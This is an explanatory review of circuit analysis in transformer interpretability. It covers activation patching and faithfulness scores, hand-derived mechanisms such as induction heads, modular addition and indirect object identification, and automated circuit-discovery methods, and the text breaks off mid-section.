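# Circuit analysis in transformers: what it has achieved and where it stalls

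## What is a circuit, and how is a proposed circuit tested?

Circuit analysis is a method of explaining a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts of the network that produce it and working out what each part computes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the procedures inside trained networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers have to recover these procedures because nobody writes them. Developers design a training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the network's weights) until the network can, for example, add figures or finish sentences. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher who proposes it, produces a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Most of this research now deals with transformers,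 the type of network behind large language models.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps. The researcher decomposes the network into simpler parts, describes what each part does and how the parts interact, and validates the description by checking whether it predicts the network's behaviour, for example when someone disables a part. If the prediction fails, either the description or the choice of parts has to change. The review also criticises researchers in the field for often presenting hypotheses as conclusions before validating them.

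### How a transformer becomes a graph

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It begins by looking up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is a running sum:

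$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the vector after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is what that layer's attention adds, and $m^{(i)}$ is what its MLP adds. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes how strongly one position should draw on each earlier position, then copies information from the earlier positions to that one. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time. One matrix turns that position's vector into a longer list of neuron values, a nonlinear function acts on those values, and a second matrix turns the result into an update of the original length. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream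 into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

In standard descriptions of attention, the heads' outputs are joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own matrix and adding up the results. The heads in a layer therefore work independently and can be studied separately.

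Whatever an early head adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later part cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed layer 20 directly. One can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are its parts, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges.

Researchers choose which parts of a model to treat as nodes, so a claim to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of node. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, drew such graphs for several small open models in two ways. The graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were individual MLP neurons. Even a choice that looks minor can change the result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits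 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The circuits were about a hundred times smaller when the nodes were the neuron values inside the MLP rather than the coordinates of the vector that the MLP writes out. Researchers can also treat each weight as an edge, which gives a still finer graph, but this is practical mainly where most weights are zero.

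### Features and superposition

Heads and neurons are convenient nodes because they are already part of the architecture, but they often have no single recognisable function. One neuron or head may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore prefer to work with features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the values it computes on a given input), or a learned unit, that represents something recognisable, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural".

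The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated features is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks trained on artificial data. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular and so overlap slightly. If most features are absent most of the time, these overlaps rarely cause problems, and a network benefits from storing the extra features. However, an active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others that overlap with it, an effect called interference.

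Such packing would be useful in language models. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), they must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, plus any more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. But the direct evidence comes largely from toy networks, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

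If the hypothesis holds, the natural nodes are hidden, and researchers have to train extra networks to separate them. The most common of these, the sparse autoencoder, approximates an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. A circuit whose nodes are these features therefore partly describes the approximation rather than the original model, which matters when the circuit is tested.

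### Ablation and patching

The basic test is to interfere with a part and see what changes. Ablation replaces a part's activation with a value that should carry no information about the task. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it has no special meaning to the rest of the network and may be unlike any activation that occurred in training. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over many inputs, which is usually milder, but an average can also be abnormal. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean falls in the empty middle. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the part's actual activation on another input.

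Activation patching puts this last idea to more precise use, by choosing the other input with care. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find where a model handles the landmark, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the output of every MLP layer;
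2. run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one MLP layer's output with the saved one;
3. compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an undisturbed run;
4. repeat for each layer in turn.

A layer that shifts the answer towards "Paris" carries information about the landmark. The experiment cannot detect parts that respond to what the prompts share, such as being English sentences about a location. Finding those parts requires different pairs of prompts. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find the parts that respond to language, and contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" would find the parts that respond to the attribute being asked about.

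Patching a node changes what every later node receives. To test a single edge, a researcher swaps the value only in the input to one later node, while the others still receive the original value. This can distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that affects it through other nodes.

The direction of the copying also matters. If the Colosseum prompt is the clean input and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer "Rome." This is called noising. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore "Rome." The two procedures can give quite different lists of parts.

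Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show why noising and denoising can identify different components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires when it receives both words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the two word embeddings, because losing any one of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron recovers the completion because its activation already reflects both words.

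Noising may overlook redundant parts, because removing one changes little when another is enough on its own. Some models have "backup" heads that contribute little until a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task, which can make that important head look dispensable. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Scoring a whole circuit

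Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test all of it at once. For sufficiency, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For necessity, they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. The usual measure of sufficiency is the faithfulness score, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write as

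$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the "empty circuit", the model with every part ablated. The quantity $m$ measures the behaviour, and is most often the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, so that it rates the correct answer about twenty times as probable as the wrong one. With everything ablated the difference is −1.0, a mild preference for the wrong answer. The circuit alone reaches 2.2. Then

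$$f = \frac{2.2 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.2}{4.0} = 0.8$$

and the circuit recovers 80% of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model. Whether that is enough depends on whom one asks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give 80% as the general target, while *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) requires 85%.

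A necessity score can use the same scale. If ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.2, the loss is 2.8 out of a possible 4.0, or 0.7. The remaining parts can still produce some of the behaviour, perhaps through backups. But removing a large piece of any network does some damage, so a drop is weak evidence without a control. Li and Subramani subtract the damage caused by ablating a random set of parts of the same number and type. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of equal size, and every circuit outperforms all 100. This gives the circuits some support, but the test is easy to pass because randomly chosen edges rarely form a working path.

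A faithfulness score is informative only alongside the share of the network that the circuit uses, because the full model scores exactly 1 but explains nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore judge a discovery method on a curve of faithfulness across circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

A score can exceed 1. Some heads consistently make the correct answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. If the circuit in the example reached 3.6, its score would be 1.15. This would be a defect in the explanation, because the real model includes those heads. A score near 1 can also result from two mistakes that cancel, if the circuit omits some helpful parts and all the harmful ones.

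A more troubling problem is that the number depends heavily on the details of the experiment. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the most studied circuit in any language model, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". In the original evaluation, which used mean ablation on nodes, the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Ablating edges instead, which arguably fits the original hypothesis better, gave a median well over 100%, and other reasonable variations gave scores below zero. Even with a fixed method, results varied widely between prompts, so a good average could hide many failures.

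Results differ between ablation methods partly because the ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation removes everything a part contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies between them, namely which name it should be. The two methods therefore test for different circuits, and Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until researchers specify the ablation and the metric. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore seldom comparable.

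Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit works the way the model does, because the formula compares only outputs, and different procedures can produce the same output. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and ran a standard discovery method on the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. The method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on each task separately failed on the other, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The combined circuit evidently consisted of two separate mechanisms, but its scores did not show this.

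The gap is wider when the circuit consists of learned substitutes for the model's own parts. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) built a tiny network that computes absolute values, then trained a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active layer, to imitate it. When one data point was repeated often in the training data, the transcoder developed a unit that activated on that point and produced the stored answer. The original network has no such unit. Olah calls an explanation mechanistically faithful if it describes the computation that the model really performs. An unfaithful substitute may match the model on familiar inputs but differ on new ones, where one would want to rely on the explanation.

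### One prompt or every input, activations or weights

All the tests so far use particular inputs, and their results hold for those inputs. The narrowest explanations cover a single prompt. For instance, the method in *Circuit Tracing* produces an attribution graph, which maps how features contributed to one output on one prompt. Most published circuits cover somewhat more, typically a few sentence templates with different words in the slots. A global explanation would describe what a mechanism does on any input, including untested ones. The difference matters considerably for safety, because even if a local explanation correctly accounts for good behaviour on some inputs, a different mechanism could take over on others.

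Running more prompts covers more of the possible inputs, but never all of them. The alternative is to try to derive the mechanism from the weights, which stay the same whatever the input. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field has concentrated on activations, the values that appear inside the model on sample inputs, and has paid little attention to how the weights compute them.

The simplest transformer Elhage and colleagues consider has no layers. It turns a token into a vector with a matrix $W_E$, then turns the vector into logits with a matrix $W_U$. The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, and the entry for "Barack" and "Obama" is how much the first word raises the score of the second. Reading the table is enough to know what the model does on every input. In a larger model, the matrix with which one layer writes can similarly be multiplied with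 the matrix with which a later layer reads, even if the layers are far apart. The product gives the direct connection between the two layers, called a virtual weight.

In a real transformer the table is much harder to read. Attention patterns and MLP neurons respond nonlinearly to the input, so a large virtual weight shows that a signal could pass between two parts, but not when it does. Superposition also creates interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe these weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to global circuit analysis, and say they turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid them.

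## Which mechanisms have been worked out in detail?

Weights are easiest to read in a transformer that has attention layers but no MLPs, so Elhage and colleagues began there in 2021. They used the weights to explain how a two-layer model repeats sequences it has already seen. Over the next two years, researchers worked out three more mechanisms by hand: how a very small transformer adds numbers, how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, and how GPT-2 Small picks a year later than a given one. Later researchers have kept most of the parts in these accounts but changed the explanation of how some of them work.

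### Attention-only transformers and induction heads

Take a model with one attention layer and no MLP. Let $t_j$ stand for the token at position $j$, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Leaving aside position information and layer normalisation (a rescaling step), the logits at position $i$ are

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

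The first term is the direct path from input to output, the same table of token pairs as in a model with no layers. Every other term is a path through one head $h$, where $A^h_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in that head. Rewriting a model as a sum of paths is called path expansion.

The expansion separates a head's QK (query-key) matrix, which sets the positions it attends to, from its OV (output-value) matrix, which sets what it copies. The QK score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $(W_E t_i)^\top W_{QK}^h (W_E t_j)$, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The product $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ has an entry for every pair of tokens, which gives how much attending to one raises the logit of the other. Computing both matrices requires only the weights, not sample text.

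Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models copy. They counted 10 out of 12 in one model, using a summary measure that they considered imperfect. The tables also revealed mistakes that the models make. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because the word "keep" has the same effect on the output whichever later word attends to it. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read, so in practice the researchers looked for the largest ones.

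With two layers, one head can use what another has written. The most important result is the induction head, which continues a sequence $A\,B \ldots A$ with $B$. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at the position of $B$ attends to the token before it and adds a transformed copy of $A$. The position now holds $x_B = W_E t_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_A$.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second $A$ scores every earlier position. Its score for the position of $B$ is
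$$(W_E t_A)^\top W_{QK}\, x_B = t_A^\top \left(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\right) t_B + t_A^\top \left(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\right) t_A$$
The last term compares the current token with the token that came just before $B$. Both are $A$. If the matrix in that term has large values on its diagonal, where each token meets itself, the score is high and the head attends to $B$.
3. The head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of $B$.

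(For simplicity, this leaves out anything that first-layer heads add at the second $A$.)

The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens $A$ and $B$ are, so it should work even on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the tokens the mechanism predicts. They also checked that the matrices in steps 2 and 3 had the mathematical properties expected of matching and copying.

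The original article reported that the induction heads relied on a single first-layer head. This was partly wrong because of a bug in the team's code. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction did not change the basic mechanism, and by February 2023 several other researchers had reproduced the general results.

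MLPs stopped the expansion from going further. An attention layer is linear if its attention pattern is held fixed, so one can multiply the matrices on either side of it. An MLP's nonlinear function prevents this, because its response to a sum of signals is not the sum of its responses to each. The weights still show how strongly a token affects a neuron in the first MLP, and how a neuron in the last MLP affects the logits, but one cannot multiply through the neuron to get a single path. (Bilinear layers avoid this problem by replacing the usual function with a multiplication.) MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could cover less than a third of such a model.

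### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained a transformer that does have an MLP. They trained a one-layer model with 512 neurons to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This is clock arithmetic, like 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The task's known mathematical structure helped them explain the model.

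According to their account, the model places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and then adds the angles:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. The frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, with $k$ a whole number, sets how far round the circle one moves for each unit.
2. The attention layer and the MLP combine these values using two school identities:
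$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output matrices compute $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder.
4. The model adds up these scores over several frequencies.

On the 12-hour clock, each unit is 30°. 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 6 is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The first identity gives a cosine of $(-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$ and the second gives a sine of $(-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$, which together give the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock.

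The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score almost as high, at 0.87. Adding a second circle, on which each unit is 150°, widens the gap because the neighbours score −0.87 there. Over the two circles, the right answer totals 2 and no other answer totals more than 1. With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, so using several frequencies helps a lot. The main model in the paper used five frequencies.

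The evidence for this account is unusually good. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits is almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits made the model much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. Only 12,769 pairs of inputs are possible, so the researchers could analyse the logits for all of them.

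The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues study "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples early but succeeds on unseen ones only much later. On this task, that happened after about 10,000 passes through the data. Because they knew which frequencies to watch, they could see the mechanism forming gradually from about pass 1,400. Performance on unseen examples improved suddenly only later, as the model lost what it had memorised.

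Step 2 has not held up so well. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm above the Clock and described a network that seemed to use another, which they called the Pizza. This network's attention was fixed and uniform, so it could only average the two numbers' vectors. The average of 8 and 6 lies halfway between 240° and 180°, at 210°. Pairs that add up to 2 all have their average on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line it is on. The resulting logit is

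$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The method's weakness is the first factor, which falls to zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 8 and 2, because their average is the centre, which lies on every line. The network got only 32.8% of sums right using one circle but 91.4% using three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in this network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm.

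Two later papers dispute this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a band of candidates, and only the right answer lies in all the bands. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fit that prediction well. However, a description this general would cover both algorithms even if networks did use two.

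In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one supposed Clock and one supposed Pizza, and studied all the neurons of a given frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, as expected if the two vectors are added, as in the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. If so, the 2023 account is still right about the circles and the frequencies, but attention mostly adds the two numbers' vectors and the MLP does the nonlinear work. The circles seem fairly general, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features, combined through trigonometric identities, in an image-generating model that had learned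 the task from pictures.

Nearly three years later, researchers still disagreed about the basics of how a one-layer network does modular arithmetic, even though they could inspect every possible input.

### Indirect object identification

GPT-2 Small learned from ordinary text, so nobody could start from a formula. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple procedure would do: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The researchers started from the logits and worked backwards, patching one path at a time to find which heads affected the answer, then which heads affected those. They arrived at 26 attention heads in seven groups:

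| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads (three groups) | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Bring this information to the last word and steer attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are disabled |
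| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John" more than the name itself, and the name movers then attend less to that position. The induction heads help supply this position, which is not the function Elhage and colleagues had described for them. A head's usual function may therefore not predict its role in a particular circuit.

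Wang and colleagues' circuit had 87% faithfulness, but a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads scored about as well. Because a high score therefore didn't prove that a circuit was complete, they also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the removal should affect both equally.

"Interpretability in the Wild" compared its circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The two behaved similarly when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group. But a search for the most damaging combinations found a gap of up to 3.09 between their logit differences, compared with a normal logit difference of 3.56. Components outside the circuit can evidently perform much of the task. An earlier result had suggested this, since disabling all three name movers at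 once reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads compensated.

As a check, the researchers used the circuit to design sentences that should confuse the model. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

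"Interpretability in the Wild" leaves a good deal unexplained about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, including why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do and what the MLPs contribute. The model can still do the task when almost any single MLP is disabled, but it fails when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled together.

The negative name movers were puzzling because they work against the right answer. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), McDougall and colleagues later identified one of them, head 7 in layer 10, as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word already in the text when earlier layers predict that it will come next. Its role in this circuit may therefore be a side effect of a more general function. The circuit is also specific to GPT-2 Small. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model with a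 different architecture, Mamba, that solves the same task by shifting each name one position forward and doing the key operations in a single layer. The same review reports that one attention layer with two heads is enough for a simplified symbolic version of the task.

The most substantial revision is *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues had averaged over 15 sentence templates, whereas Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt, recording which heads took part and what signals passed between them. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear clusters, depending on which name came first.

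In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name, "Kelly". In prompts like this, four heads mark the second name with a signal that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the last word, and a name mover, head 9 in layer 9, attends to "Kelly" because the signals match. This mechanism cannot work when the right answer is the first name. In those prompts, the same name mover responds to vaguer signals about parallel or repeated structure.

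The original account is still right that the name mover does the same job in both cases, but explaining how it finds the name now requires at least two mechanisms. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters, because a language model wrote and graded them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small passed the test for a meaningful description. The split also does not carry over to other models. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits varied mainly with the wording of the sentence and much less with the order of the names. Rai and colleagues found separately that circuits for one variant of the task often fail on another.

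### Greater-than

Attention heads seem to do most of the computation in the indirect object circuit, or at least the researchers looked mainly there. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a task in which the MLPs clearly matter. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small gives most of the probability to endings above 32. Seven attention heads carry the "32" to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last four layers use it to make later years more likely. This circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance.

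How the MLPs make the comparison remains open. No single neuron does it. Each one favours some years and disfavours others, and the ten most important neurons in one MLP add up to a rough version of "greater than". The years lie in order in the vectors that the MLPs receive, but removing this ordering made little difference, so it probably doesn't explain the comparison. The MLPs could be storing a list of later years for each starting year.

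The circuit also runs on prompts where a later year is wrong. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model again predicts a later year, using the same parts. Calling it a circuit for "greater than" therefore overstates what it does. Franco and colleagues' method recovers mostly the same parts for this task, which supports the original list, but it does not trace what happens inside the MLPs either.

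### What the four cases have in common

All four explanations concern small models and narrow tasks. The attention-only transformers had at most two layers. GPT-2 Small, the largest model of the four, has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and researchers studied it on single sentences or short passages built from templates. The names in the prompts had to be single tokens, and Hanna and colleagues excluded any year that the tokenizer does not split into two two-digit tokens.

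Only the first two cases go much beyond such samples. The analysis of the induction head derives its behavior from the weights for any pair of tokens, and the modular addition model has so few inputs that researchers could examine them all. Both analyses depended on removing something that makes language models difficult, since the induction head was studied in a model without MLPs and the modular addition model does not process language.

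The work was also slow. Nanda and colleagues mention "significant amounts of manual effort" for their one-layer model, and Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the induction and duplicate-token heads for lack of time. At each step, a person had to guess what a part did and design an experiment to test the guess. This is manageable for 26 heads, but not for the thousands of heads and millions of neurons in a large model.

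## What do automatically discovered circuits tell us about a task?

Much of the work in the indirect object and greater-than studies was patching one part after another, which a program can do. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) split the usual workflow into three steps: choosing a behaviour, prompts and a metric; choosing what counts as a node; and patching until only the necessary connections remain. They automated the last step. People still have to do the other two and work out what the surviving parts compute.

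A program will return a circuit for any set of prompts, sometimes within seconds. The evidence up to late 2026 is fairly discouraging about whether such circuits describe how the model does the task, especially when they are made of whole attention heads and MLP layers.

### How the search works and what it costs

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the model's whole graph and works backwards from the output. Like ordinary activation patching, it needs clean prompts that produce the behaviour and corrupted prompts that do not. At each node, ACDC goes through the incoming edges one at a time:

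1. It replaces the signal on the edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model.
3. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, it leaves the edge out for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

The distance in step 2 is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, ACDC drops the edge $e$ when

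$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, and a 13-billion-parameter model has almost 3.9 million edges at the same level of detail.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced later in 2023, estimates the effect of every edge at once. It relies on gradients, which training software already computes. The gradient of the metric $L$ with respect to an activation is the rate at which $L$ would change if the activation changed slightly. Multiplying this rate by the change that patching would make gives an estimate of the patching effect. For a part $c$ with activation $a_c$, a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the score is

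$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

The program scores each edge using the gradient with respect to the input of the node the edge leads into, then keeps the highest-scoring edges. For each pair of prompts, scoring takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

EAP's estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation. Suppose that $L = \min(a, 1)$, so the metric rises with an activation $a$ until it reaches 1 and then stays level. If patching changes $a$ from 3 to 0, the true effect is −1. But the gradient at $a = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives the part a score of zero, as if it were irrelevant.

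EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, then

$$\hat{e}_c^{\,\mathrm{IG}} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

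The paper that introduced the method recommends $m = 5$. In the example, the five points are $a = 0$, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the score is $0.4 \times (0 - 3) = -1.2$, close to the true effect. This takes five backward passes instead of one. Relevance patching (RelP), a 2025 method, needs only one. It leaves the forward computation unchanged but treats attention patterns and some other nonlinear quantities as constants when it computes the gradient.

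All these gradient methods score each edge without checking what happens when many other edges are missing too. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead trained a choice of edges as a whole. Edge Pruning gives the edge from node $j$ to node $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and the output of node $i$ becomes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big]\Big)$$

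where $f_i$ is the node's usual computation, $y_j$ is the output of an earlier node in the current run, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is that node's output on the corrupted prompt. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the masks, keeping the predictions close to the full model's while pushing most masks towards 0. At the end, the program rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, using one H100 GPU. Every circuit left out about 96.6% of the edges.

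| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

According to Bhaskar and colleagues, guessing at random between the two names gives a divergence of 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning's circuit did better than a guess. They did not test EAP-IG. But Edge Pruning needs a lot of memory because it has to store every earlier node's output separately instead of keeping one running sum. For CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

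### Standing on the benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, summarises a method's faithfulness scores across circuit sizes in two ways. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the full model.

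*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods. The table gives some of the CMD scores. The last row is an entry by Nikankin and colleagues, who recomputed EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the data and removed edges that helped in some resamples and hurt in others.

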